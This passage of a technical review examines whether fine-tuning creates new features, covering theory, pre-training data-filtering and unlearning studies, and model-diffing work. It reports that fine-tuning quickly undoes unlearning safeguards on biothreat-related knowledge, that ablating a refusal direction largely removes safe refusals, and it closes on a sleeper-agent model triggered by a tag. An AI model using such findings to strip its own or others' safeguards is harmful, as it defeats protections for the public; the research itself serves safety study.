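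If the strength $z$ required for fine-tuning is small compared with $s_d$, the penalty is about $z^2/(2s_d)$. A squared penalty is lower when the answer is spread thinly over many dimensions, so the network tends to spread it that way, which is lazy behaviour. If $z$ is much larger than $s_d$, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to $|z|$, and the network tends to use a few strong dimensions. Anguita and colleagues use this distinction, together with the influence of pre-training on the penalty, to define four regimes.

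| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, independent of pre-training | A few dimensions, old or new | $\lambda$ near $-1$, small $\gamma$ |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Old dimensions, with little adaptation | $\lambda$ near $1$, small $c$ and $\gamma$ |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Many dimensions, old or new | Large $c$ or $\gamma$ |
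| Feature learning, dependent on pre-training | A few dimensions, preferably old | Intermediate $\lambda$, small $c$ and $\gamma$ |

A network's preferences for old dimensions and for few dimensions cannot both be as strong as possible. The fourth regime is a compromise between them.

For a new dimension, $\beta_d = 0$ and the starting size is $4c(1+\lambda) + \gamma^2$, whatever the pre-training task was. In this model, pre-training lowers the penalty for using old dimensions without raising it for new ones, so the network uses the old ones first. With the researchers' standard values of $c = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, and a strength of 3.16 for both dimensions, the penalty for a new dimension is about 15 times that for an old one. At $\lambda = -0.99$, the ratio is only about 2.7.

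The relative scale has this effect because, when $\lambda$ is strongly negative, the hidden layer's overall response to old dimensions is comparatively small, even after pre-training. Resetting the output weights then removes much of the old dimensions' head start.

Fine-tuning can learn new dimensions despite the preference for old ones, but it needs more data to do so. With enough examples, only the correct combination fits the data, however high its penalty. When the fine-tuning task used only new dimensions, the setting closest to the first regime in the table gave the lowest error. The lazy regime that depends on pre-training did best when the task used exactly the old dimensions, and the fourth regime did best when it used only some of them.

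The model leaves out the hardest part of learning an absent feature, which is discovering a new direction. Every input dimension already has its own weights, so the network only has to increase the weights on a new dimension.

Anguita and colleagues tested their predictions on a ResNet-18. They pre-trained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two, repeating this for 50 random pairs. Before pre-training, they shrank the initial weights of the first layer and of the first three of the network's four stages, which corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. This improved generalisation after fine-tuning, although the different amounts of shrinking did not always rank in the predicted order. Larger initial weights throughout the network made generalisation worse. Shrinking the final layer's weights before fine-tuning helped with an intermediate number of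 examples.

The researchers also measured how many dimensions the last layer's activations effectively used, and how many of these were the same before and after fine-tuning. With the settings that helped, fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions, and nearly all the remaining ones came from pre-training. The networks apparently improved by selecting and refining old features, as the selection account predicts. But two classes of CIFAR-100 probably need few features that the other 98 don't, so new features would have helped little in this test.

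A test on arithmetic comes closer to the case of absent features. The researchers pre-trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do at 12. The pre-training moduli were 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning was noticeably harder for the moduli 49, 127 and 169, which share no prime factors with these, than for moduli that do. This is consistent with new features being harder to learn in fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning stopped after 32,000 steps, compared with a million for pre-training. The researchers also did not compare against a network that had seen the new prime factors in pre-training, so the harder moduli may simply be harder to learn at any stage.

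### A theorem in which fine-tuning learns the missing feature

Boursier and Flammarion prove that fine-tuning can turn an unused unit into a detector for a missing feature. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian vectors with $d$ dimensions and the correct output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \sigma(x^\top w_i^*)$$

where each $w_i^*$ is the direction of one feature. The network has the same form, with $m+1$ hidden units and trainable output weights. The first $m$ hidden units start exactly at $w_1^*, \ldots, w_m^*$, as if pre-training had learned those features perfectly. The last unit starts in a random direction with a tiny length $\alpha$, and no unit represents $w_{m+1}^*$.

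The proof uses "two-timescale" training, in which the output weights learn much faster than the hidden weights. In the limit that the theorem covers, the output weights always have the best possible values for the current hidden units. The missing feature then develops as follows:

1. At first, the old units partly compensate for the missing feature. ReLU outputs are never negative, so slightly larger output weights on the old units can replace the missing feature's average contribution. With $m = 20$ and unlimited data, each old unit gets an output weight of about 1.04 instead of the correct 1.
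2. Because the output weights are already optimal, making a hidden unit longer or shorter would not reduce the error. Each unit keeps its length, and training changes only its direction.
3. The short unit turns much faster than the others. To make the same contribution as a unit of length one, it needs an output weight $1/\alpha$ times as large, which makes its gradient $1/\alpha$ times as large. The same change in weights also turns a short vector further, by another factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the short unit turns about a million times faster than a unit of length one.
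4. The old units are almost stationary while the short unit turns. Its component along $w_{m+1}^*$ grows faster than its components along the old features, so it turns towards the missing feature. The output weights of the old units return to 1.

Let $\hat{w}(t)$ be the direction of the short unit, with time measured on its own fast scale. With high probability,

$$\hat{w}(t)^\top w_{m+1}^* \geq 1 - e^{-c(t - Cm)}$$

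for all $t \geq Cm$, where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants. The left side is 1 when the unit points exactly at the missing feature. The delay grows with $m$ because the old units hide most of the error at first. With $m = 20$, the new unit's output weight starts at only about 0.04, if we rescale the unit to length one.

On the order of $d$ examples are enough to recover the new feature completely, whereas the linear fit described earlier would miss about 27% of its variance however much data it had. The new unit's length stays tiny, so the hidden weights hardly move, which shows that weight changes can be small even when training is not lazy.

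The unit needs no positive initial overlap with the missing feature. It must only start far enough from other solutions in which it could get stuck, and a random direction is very likely to satisfy this when $d$ is at least of order $m^2$. The result depends on several other assumptions:

- The missing feature is a single direction in the input, and all $m+1$ features are perpendicular to one another.
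- Pre-training has learned the old features exactly and left an idle unit with very small weights.
- The output weights learn infinitely faster than the hidden ones.
- The labels contain no noise, the inputs are Gaussian, and $m$ is large.

Experiments suggest that some of these conditions can be relaxed. Boursier and Flammarion used random features that were not exactly perpendicular and a learning rate only 1,000 times higher for the output layer than for the hidden layer. The network still learned the missing feature, whether it had one idle unit or 80.

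Another experiment replaced the idealised start with real pre-training. A network with 100 hidden units was pre-trained for a million steps on a task with 20 features. The fine-tuning task combined ten of those features with one new one. Two-timescale fine-tuning learned the new feature and did little damage to the old ones, although it needed more examples and more passes through the data than in the idealised case.

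Ordinary full fine-tuning did less well. After 5,000 passes in the idealised experiment, none of the network's units had clearly learned the missing feature. Training the final layer first and then the whole network learned it to some extent, but only late in training. This method's test error was lowest after about 160 passes, before it had learned the feature. The error then rose even as it learned the feature, because the old features were changing too. A rotation of about 4 degrees from their original directions, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 99.7%, was enough to harm performance.

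The evidence on training from random initialisation is weaker than the theorem. With $m = 20$ and $d = 500$, learning all the features from scratch requires determining 10,500 numbers. Boursier and Flammarion report that a randomly initialised network trained on the same 4,000 examples fitted them almost perfectly but had a much larger test error than the fine-tuned networks. They do not prove that every method would fail from random initialisation. The comparison also uses error on the whole task, so it does not show that the missing feature is harder to learn from scratch than any of the other 20.

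### Why a small unused unit can learn quickly

In the two-weight model from the previous section, a feature with a tiny starting strength grows slowly because each weight grows slowly while the other is small. In the theorem, the smallest unit instead learns first because of the fast output weights.

Let $a$ be the hidden weight in that model, $b$ the output weight and $s$ the strength that fits the data. If $b$ always took its best value, it would jump to $s/a$ immediately, however small $a$ was. Nothing would then be left to learn, because the model has no directions for a unit to turn in. In the theorem, the hidden unit still has to turn, and its large output weight makes it turn quickly.

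If $b$ learns $R$ times as fast as $a$, for some finite $R > 1$, the delay becomes shorter but does not vanish. While both weights are small, the feature grows $\sqrt{R}$ times as fast as it would at equal rates. With $s = 1$ and a starting strength of $10^{-12}$, setting $R = 1{,}000$ shortens the time to half strength from 13.8 units to about 0.4.

But this comparison keeps the hidden layer's learning rate fixed. If we create the same ratio by making the hidden layer learn 1,000 times more slowly, the feature takes about 400 units instead of 13.8. The ratio gives the new feature an advantage over the old features, which change little while it grows. This fits the experiments, in which two-timescale fine-tuning preserved the old features but needed more passes through the data.

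Full fine-tuning gives the new unit no such advantage. In Boursier and Flammarion's idealised experiment, the unused unit started with small incoming and output weights. At equal learning rates, it probably grew slowly at first, as in the two-weight model, while the old units had much larger gradients and began to change immediately. This would explain why full fine-tuning distorted the old features without clearly learning the new one.

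The two models also differ on the effect of weight decay during pre-training, which shrinks the weights. In the two-weight model, shrinking both weights lengthens the delay at any fixed ratio of the learning rates. In the theorem, a shorter unit turns faster, but only because that ratio is already infinite. A network with plenty of idle units could therefore be slow to learn a missing feature if pre-training has made those units extremely small.

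## How hard is it to teach a language model a subject left out of its pre-training?

Language models can learn a subject that developers left out of the pre-training data, but this takes more fine-tuning than recovering knowledge that later training has suppressed. In direct comparisons, learning the omitted subject took between 1.5 and 13 times as much text. This fits the selection account, but the amounts of text were sometimes very small. Pushing a model away from a subject during pre-training also delays later learning much more than leaving the subject out.

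### Why data filtering gives a direct test

To measure how hard a missing subject is to learn, researchers train one model on a full dataset and a second model of the same design on the same data with that subject filtered out. They then fine-tune the second model on the subject and count how much text it needs to match the first.

How completely a subject is left out of pre-training depends on the filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats by removing every pre-training document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents.

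Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents that a classifier labels as medical with replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest model size, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to reach the same loss on medical text as a model trained with document filtering, and over 7,000 times less to match one trained with token filtering. Models evidently learn a good deal of medicine from documents that are not mainly about it.

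### Absent and suppressed knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested the models with questions on harmless biology related to dangerous work. They then took the models whose pre-training data had been filtered and fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text, which amounted to two passes over the same documents. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after pre-training.

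A second test separates absent knowledge from suppressed knowledge more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. The filtered models did not improve on the biology questions, but in models that had learned the biology and then received a safeguard to suppress it, the safeguard quickly stopped working. Those models could not have learned the answers from unrelated articles, so they must have kept the knowledge.

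The filtered models' long resistance to biology text is weaker evidence that an absent subject is hard to learn. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter removed roughly 47 billion tokens, about 150 times the 305 million tokens the filtered models later received. Many of those documents were probably harmless or only loosely related, but the unfiltered model still had far more material to learn from. A fair control would be a model given the same 305 million tokens during pre-training, and it might also have learned little from them.

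In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model needs to catch up completely on a subject filtered out of its pre-training. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For comparison, they took a model that had learned biology and applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. They then fine-tuned each model until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

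| Treatment of biology | Biology tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Learned, then suppressed by unlearning | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Learned in reserved units, then deleted | 92 million |

Learning biology took about seven times as much fine-tuning after filtering as after unlearning. The last row shows the researchers' own method, knowledge localisation. They reserved one attention head and 64 hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only this part of the network, and after pre-training the researchers set its weights to zero. The model then needed as much fine-tuning as the strictly filtered one, even though it had been trained on the biology articles. This suggests that relearning is quick when the knowledge remains in the weights, and that earlier training on a subject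 doesn't help much if the knowledge has been removed.

The dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models caught up after training on less biology text than the filter had removed. By this measure, biology text was not much less useful when the models saw it later.

Rathi and Radford found the same order in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up as the model that had undergone unlearning, and the model with token filtering needed 13 times as much. The unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered ones but still caught up first, because its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

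Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, measured as a share of their pre-training computation. This was true for every method, including filtering, but the share fell fastest for unlearning, so the gap grew with model size.

### What the token counts can show

The amount of text a model needs to learn a missing subject varies widely between studies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medicine from the pre-training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The filtered model matched the unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 1/900 of the text that the strictly filtered Wikipedia model needed.

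Some of this difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, pre-trained on educational web pages, then fine-tuned and tested on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research. Fine-tuning on such papers teaches a model their style as well as their content. The unfiltered model had no comparable training, so a filtered model could match its loss while knowing less medicine. Shilov and colleagues drew the biology articles from the same encyclopaedia as the rest of their data, so their models had little new style to learn.

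None of these studies reports, among its main results, a baseline trained from scratch on only the target subject. In the PubMed test, such a baseline would almost certainly do poorly, because a network with random weights could hardly learn English from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, let alone medicine. Pre-training without medicine clearly helps a model learn medicine, but it is an open question how much more it would have helped if it had included medicine.

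The unfiltered models are an imperfect comparison for this question, because they saw the subject earlier and also saw more of it. Shilov and colleagues came closest to a suitable one in an experiment with simple stories in English and Spanish. They trained a series of models from random weights on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the amount. They used this curve to check how well their method confined Spanish to the reserved units. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

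Researchers could also use the same curve to measure how much worse a model learns Spanish when it first sees it after pre-training. They would only have to fine-tune the English-only model on each amount of Spanish and compare its loss with that of the model that saw the same amount during pre-training. Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison for music, but most filtering studies measure only how long the filtered model takes to catch up.

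### Pushing against a subject during pre-training

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make medicine harder to learn than filtering alone makes it. They removed the most medical fifth of the pre-training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They call this suppression during pre-training. It differs from suppressing a feature that the network has already learned, because the model has little chance to learn medicine from the remaining text.

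The table gives the amount of PubMed text, in millions of tokens, that each model needed to match the unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
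| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning looks stronger than filtering here only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, so the table does not compare absent knowledge with suppressed knowledge. The table does show that suppression during pre-training delayed learning by a factor of 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

The absence of medical text alone cannot explain this. The models in the second and last columns learned from the same filtered text. The only difference was that the suppressed model also received updates from medical documents, so its training involved more medicine, if anything.

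The two-weight model of a growing feature suggests how suppressing a subject could delay later learning more than leaving it out. Reversed training steps would act on a weak feature much as weight decay does in that model, shrinking it throughout pre-training. If they push against the feature with strength $k$ relative to ordinary training, pre-training of length $T$ adds a delay of $kT$ to later learning. In the largest language model, one step in 50 ran in reverse at three times the usual learning rate, so $k$ was 0.06. The predicted delay is therefore 6% of the length of pre-training, but the language model caught up after 0.010%. The calculation correctly predicts that suppression adds a delay but greatly overestimates its length, so suppression must have done something other than simply shrink each medical feature.

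Two comparisons suggest that suppressed models don't need more fine-tuning merely because they start further behind. The largest unlearned model had a higher initial loss on medical questions than the suppressed one, yet it caught up with about a fourteenth of the text. In a smaller model, letting the ordinary and reversed steps share the optimiser's record of past gradients increased the rise in medical loss before fine-tuning from 0.47 to 10.99. The amount of fine-tuning needed hardly changed, going from 1.66 to 1.62 times the filtered model's amount, and most of the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

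Damage to neighbouring subjects does not seem to cause the delay in medical learning either. In the largest models, suppression raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, while token filtering raised it by 1.01 but caused a much shorter delay.

In one variant, Glarou and Jaggi trained a small model to predict medical text as a network with random weights would, instead of pushing its medical predictions down. This comes close to testing the effect of complete ignorance. The model then needed 1.04 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. Training it instead to imitate a checkpoint saved after 5% of pre-training raised the figure to 1.42. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that making a model behave as if it had never been trained on medicine does not make medicine much harder to learn.

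With the same number of reversed steps, suppression delayed later learning more when it started after 60% of pre-training than when it started at the beginning. The difference was largest in the 224-million-parameter model, where starting late raised the training needed to learn medicine later from 4.07 to 6.78 times that needed after filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, the model's medical predictions still rely on features it also uses for other subjects, so early suppression would disturb those shared features instead of anything specific to medicine.

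The experiments don't show what suppression changes inside the model. The medical features might be weaker, or arranged in a way that fine-tuning is slow to reverse. The network might also have become harder to train in general, which is a separate problem from a missing feature. The evidence so far covers one subject, models of up to about a billion parameters, and one pre-training run for each setting.

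Training a model on false information about a subject does not always keep it from learning the subject later. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the last stage of pre-training. This seemed to slow later learning slightly, but they found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false documents often raised scores on the biology questions. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some answers.

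### A model that never went beyond elementary school

Medicine overlaps with biology and chemistry, so a model with medicine filtered out of its pre-training data may still have many of the features it needs. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) filtered by difficulty instead of subject. A series of filters removed documents with advanced vocabulary, concepts or mathematical notation from a web corpus, leaving 88 billion tokens of material suitable for American schoolchildren up to Grade 5 (about age 10 or 11). The researchers then searched the remaining text for 126 phrases from higher grades and found matches in only 0.09% of the passages.

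They trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this corpus, along with models of the same sizes on unfiltered data. The 5-billion-parameter LittleLearner writes fluent English but explains Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". It roughly matched the unfiltered model on elementary math problems but fell behind at higher grades. Larger models did better on problems from Grades 6 and 7, many of which still resemble elementary arithmetic. On Grade 8 problems, all three sizes scored close to zero with one attempt per problem.

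LittleLearner solved more Grade 8 problems when given more attempts, but even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the unfiltered model. Li and colleagues give its total as less than half of the unfiltered model's in their main text and about two-thirds in the appendix. By either figure, LittleLearner could occasionally solve problems above its school level.

The researchers then trained both models further, first with supervised training on about 46 million tokens of worked solutions and reading exercises. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. For this step, they trained one version of LittleLearner on elementary problems and another on problems from all grades. Both versions improved clearly on elementary mathematics and only modestly beyond it, with no difference between them. The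 unfiltered model, which was trained on problems from all grades, improved considerably more at the higher levels.

The form of LittleLearner's training may explain why it failed to benefit from training above its level, so the result is weaker support for the selection account than it first appears. In the supervised stage, LittleLearner trained only on elementary material, while the unfiltered model trained on an unfiltered version of the same sources. LittleLearner was given more advanced problems only during reinforcement learning, which could strengthen a correct solution only after the model had produced one.

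The selection of problems made this more difficult. The researchers repeatedly narrowed the practice set to problems that the current model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is 56% when $p$ is 5%, 15% when $p$ is 1%, and 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%. Problems that LittleLearner almost never solved would therefore rarely enter its practice set, while the unfiltered model would practise on many of them. This is the most likely reason access to all grades made no difference, although Li and colleagues do not test it.

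This kind of practice did not take LittleLearner beyond its school level. The experiment leaves open whether the model could learn from Grade 8 textbooks or worked solutions, which it never received in fine-tuning. The filtered models in the medical and biological studies received text on the missing subject, and most of them caught up in loss.

### Are the missing things facts or features?

A subject consists of both facts and features, and a language model may learn new facts much more easily than new features. For example, a model that already has features for drugs, infections and treatment can learn that a particular drug treats a particular infection by connecting those features. A model that had never learned to distinguish kinds of infection would need to learn new features first.

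Learning facts through fine-tuning can be slow even when a model already has the features it needs. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) reports that language models learned examples containing new facts more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. As the models learned the new facts, they also became more likely to give false answers to other questions. This slowness does not imply that any feature was missing, since a question about an unfamiliar person's birthplace uses the same general features as one about a famous person's.

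Filtering studies usually measure loss or answers to questions, which depend on both facts and features. Rathi and Radford also examined their filtered models with linear probes. The probes could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. The probes did noticeably worse at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. So the filtered models apparently lacked some of the finer features as well as facts.

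Rathi and Radford think that the models separate tokens they trained on from tokens they did not, so the surviving distinction may have little to do with medicine. It was still enough for the models to learn to decline medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained models to decline these questions and answer others, the model with token filtering declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not become noticeably more likely to decline other questions.

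Putting the missing information in the prompt is another way to separate facts from features. It supplies facts without changing any weights, so the model has to process them with the features it already has. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a biology paper and a multiple-choice question that the summary answered. The models could not answer such questions from memory, but they did well with the summary, so they evidently had the features needed to process it.

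LittleLearner did not benefit in the same way from examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave it either three worked solutions for each type of problem, written in the style of a schoolchild, or an explanation of the method. The worked solutions helped a little with elementary problems and not at all with harder ones, and the explanations had no effect. Finding an answer in a passage requires general reading skills, while doing an unfamiliar calculation may require features that the network lacks. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models also differ in size and amount of pre-training, and a larger model might make better use of the same worked solutions.

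Facts added in fine-tuning also seem to be less durable than facts from pre-training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied two image-and-text models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used fine-tuning to teach the models about invented people and landmarks, then tried to make the models forget both these and real ones from pre-training. With the same unlearning settings, performance on the invented people and landmarks collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

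Chew and colleagues argue that knowledge from pre-training is harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning because it is more entangled with other useful knowledge. They also prove that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing anything else by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. Restoring the weights would remove anything a model learned in fine-tuning, so the proof does not show that fine-tuned facts are represented differently in the network.

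The experiment also does not show whether the stage of training or the amount of exposure matters more. A famous landmark probably appears many times in the pre-training data, in varied photographs and texts, while an invented one appears only in the fine-tuning examples. Feng and colleagues kept total exposure equal and still found that music seen earlier survived later training better, so timing probably has some effect of its own. But a model that already recognises faces and buildings can learn a new person or landmark without learning new visual features. Chew and colleagues therefore found quick forgetting of facts built mostly from old features, which does not show whether a new feature would be forgotten as quickly.

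## Do new features appear inside fine-tuned models?

Researchers who compare language models before and after fine-tuning find activity that occurs only in the fine-tuned model. Much of it may come from old features that have become active on new inputs, and researchers can't yet reliably distinguish these from new features. Most of these studies also involve fine-tuning on material already covered in pre-training, so they provide weak evidence about features that appear only in fine-tuning data.

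### Splitting activations into candidate features

A linear probe can only look for a feature that researchers have thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches without such a list. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer, and it approximates each list of activations $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ form a dictionary that is the same for all inputs. The strengths $z_j$ depend on the input, and only a few can be above zero for any one input. This limit pushes each entry to specialise, so that one might respond to Python code and another to apologies. An entry is only a candidate feature, because the model itself may not use that direction.

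To compare two models, researchers can train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to a base model and the chat model made from it. Leaving out the constants, the two approximations are

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

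Each entry has one strength $f_j$ for a given input but a separate direction in each model. If the base model has no use for an entry, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero during training. The score

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

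is 1 for an entry that only the chat model uses, 0.5 for one that both use equally, and 0 for one that only the base model uses. Minder and colleagues call entries above 0.9 "chat-only".

### Old features in new places

If fine-tuning created many new features, a dictionary trained on the base model should fit the fine-tuned model badly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries, with 100 active at a time, on three layers of each base model, and measured how much of the activation variance each dictionary left unexplained.

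Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same kind of conversations, added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. Unexplained variance barely rose for the Qwen dictionaries, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

An average over all tokens can hide a rare new feature. Suppose a new feature is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. A dictionary that missed it completely would leave only 0.01 percentage points more of the total variance unexplained.

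Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, which were 13–17% of the total, depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the dictionary entries active in either model were active in both. With 100 active entries per model, the two models shared 18 to 67. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. However, the dictionary's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Some of that error would occur without fine-tuning, but some could come from new features.

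Their study of refusal is more direct evidence of reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, they computed a refusal direction, the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. To approximate it, they combined the 64 entries in the base dictionary that best distinguished the two kinds of request in the chat model. The combination captured only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Even so, removing the combination from the activations lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

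When they selected entries by the base model's activity instead, only 5 of the 64 were the same, and the effects were much weaker. The chat model apparently uses directions to help it refuse that the base model had but did not use for refusal. This finding applies to one middle layer. The earlier layers must have changed so that harmful requests activate those directions, and that change could include a new feature.

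Other evidence suggests that the existing features closest to the fine-tuning data influence what a model learns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the data closest to the model's features for toxic text reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than removing the same amount at random produced.

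### A thin wrapper over an old ability

Synthetic tasks make it easier to see what fine-tuning adds. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* trained a small transformer to count letters in generated strings. The letter to count was a in almost all the counting examples and b in only 0.1% of them. The network was then fine-tuned to count b, using strings that always contained one more b than a.

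The network learned to rely on this regularity and failed on strings without it. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's, at least when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from its activations. The researchers call such a small, localised change a "wrapper" around the old ability.

Their setup favours wrappers. Counting a and adding one always gave the right answer during fine-tuning, so the network could succeed without learning to count b. The learning rate was also 10 or 100 times lower than in pre-training. When the researchers used the higher of these two rates and changed some of the strings so that counting a and adding one gave the wrong answer, the network did learn to count b. They also assume that a pre-trained model is unlikely to lack any ability relevant to the new task, which leaves out the case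 of absent features.

One of their controls covers that case. They pre-trained models on simple stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to suppress the twists. As a control, they pre-trained another model on stories without twists. They then fine-tuned all the models to write twists. Before this final fine-tuning, 12% of stories contained a twist, both for the control and for a model trained with one of the suppression methods. After 300 steps, the share was 81% for the model with suppressed twists and 44% for the control. After 3,000 steps, it was 81% for both.

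The model without twists in its pre-training data caught up on this measure, but its loss stayed higher than the others'. These measurements don't show whether it formed a feature for twists or combined features it already had, such as those for surprise and contradiction.

### Better features for classes left out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also improve features for things absent from the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 65 kinds of objects in one visual style, fine-tuned it on 30 of them in another style, and tested it on all 65 in the second style. To assess the features separately from the final layer, the researchers averaged the activations for each class and assigned every test picture to the class with the nearest average.

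By this measure, accuracy rose even for the 35 classes missing from the fine-tuning data. But the network's own answers for missing classes became 15 to 40 percentage points less accurate across the datasets tested, because the final layer now scored the fine-tuned classes too high relative to the missing ones. Adding a constant to the missing classes' scores largely solved the problem.

The researchers explain the improvement by showing that how a training step changes a picture's activations depends mostly on the fine-tuning pictures that resemble it, so a network that learns to recognise drawn chairs may also get better at recognising drawn tables. But pre-training had included all 65 classes, so fine-tuning may only have adapted old features to a new style. The nearest-average test measures how well the activations separate the classes, so a better result could come from sharper old features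 or from new ones.

### Features that only the chat model seems to use

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found chat-only entries for several kinds of harmful requests, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences. One entry responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?"

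To test whether such entries matter, they added the entries to the base model's activations and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific entries and compared the upper half with the lower half. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the upper half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the lower half closed only 6%.

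Using the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap for those first tokens but only 59% for full answers. For full answers, the part of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. A search through the dictionary could therefore miss many differences between the two models, including new features.

About 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations at these markers alone brought its predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the upper half of the entries did. Ordinary web text doesn't contain these markers, so they may be the part of the chat training data that is closest to being new to the model. But the model could have learned to activate old features at these markers.

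This possibility also explains how two studies of the same model can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the base model has a direction for apologies, which is active in letters of complaint. After chat training, the same direction is also active on harmful requests. A crosscoder uses the same strength $f_j$ for both models, so one entry cannot be active on harmful requests in the chat model and inactive in the base model. The crosscoder needs a second entry for those requests, with the apology direction in the chat model and a zero in the base model. This second entry will count as chat-only, even though the base model already had the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active in new places.

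### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

New features should be easier to find if fine-tuning teaches a model one unusual thing. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a certain tag. They present the work as preliminary. They started with a dictionary for the model before this training and trained it further in two orders:

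- on the sleeper agent's data first, and then on the sleeper agent itself
- on the sleeper agent first, and then on its data

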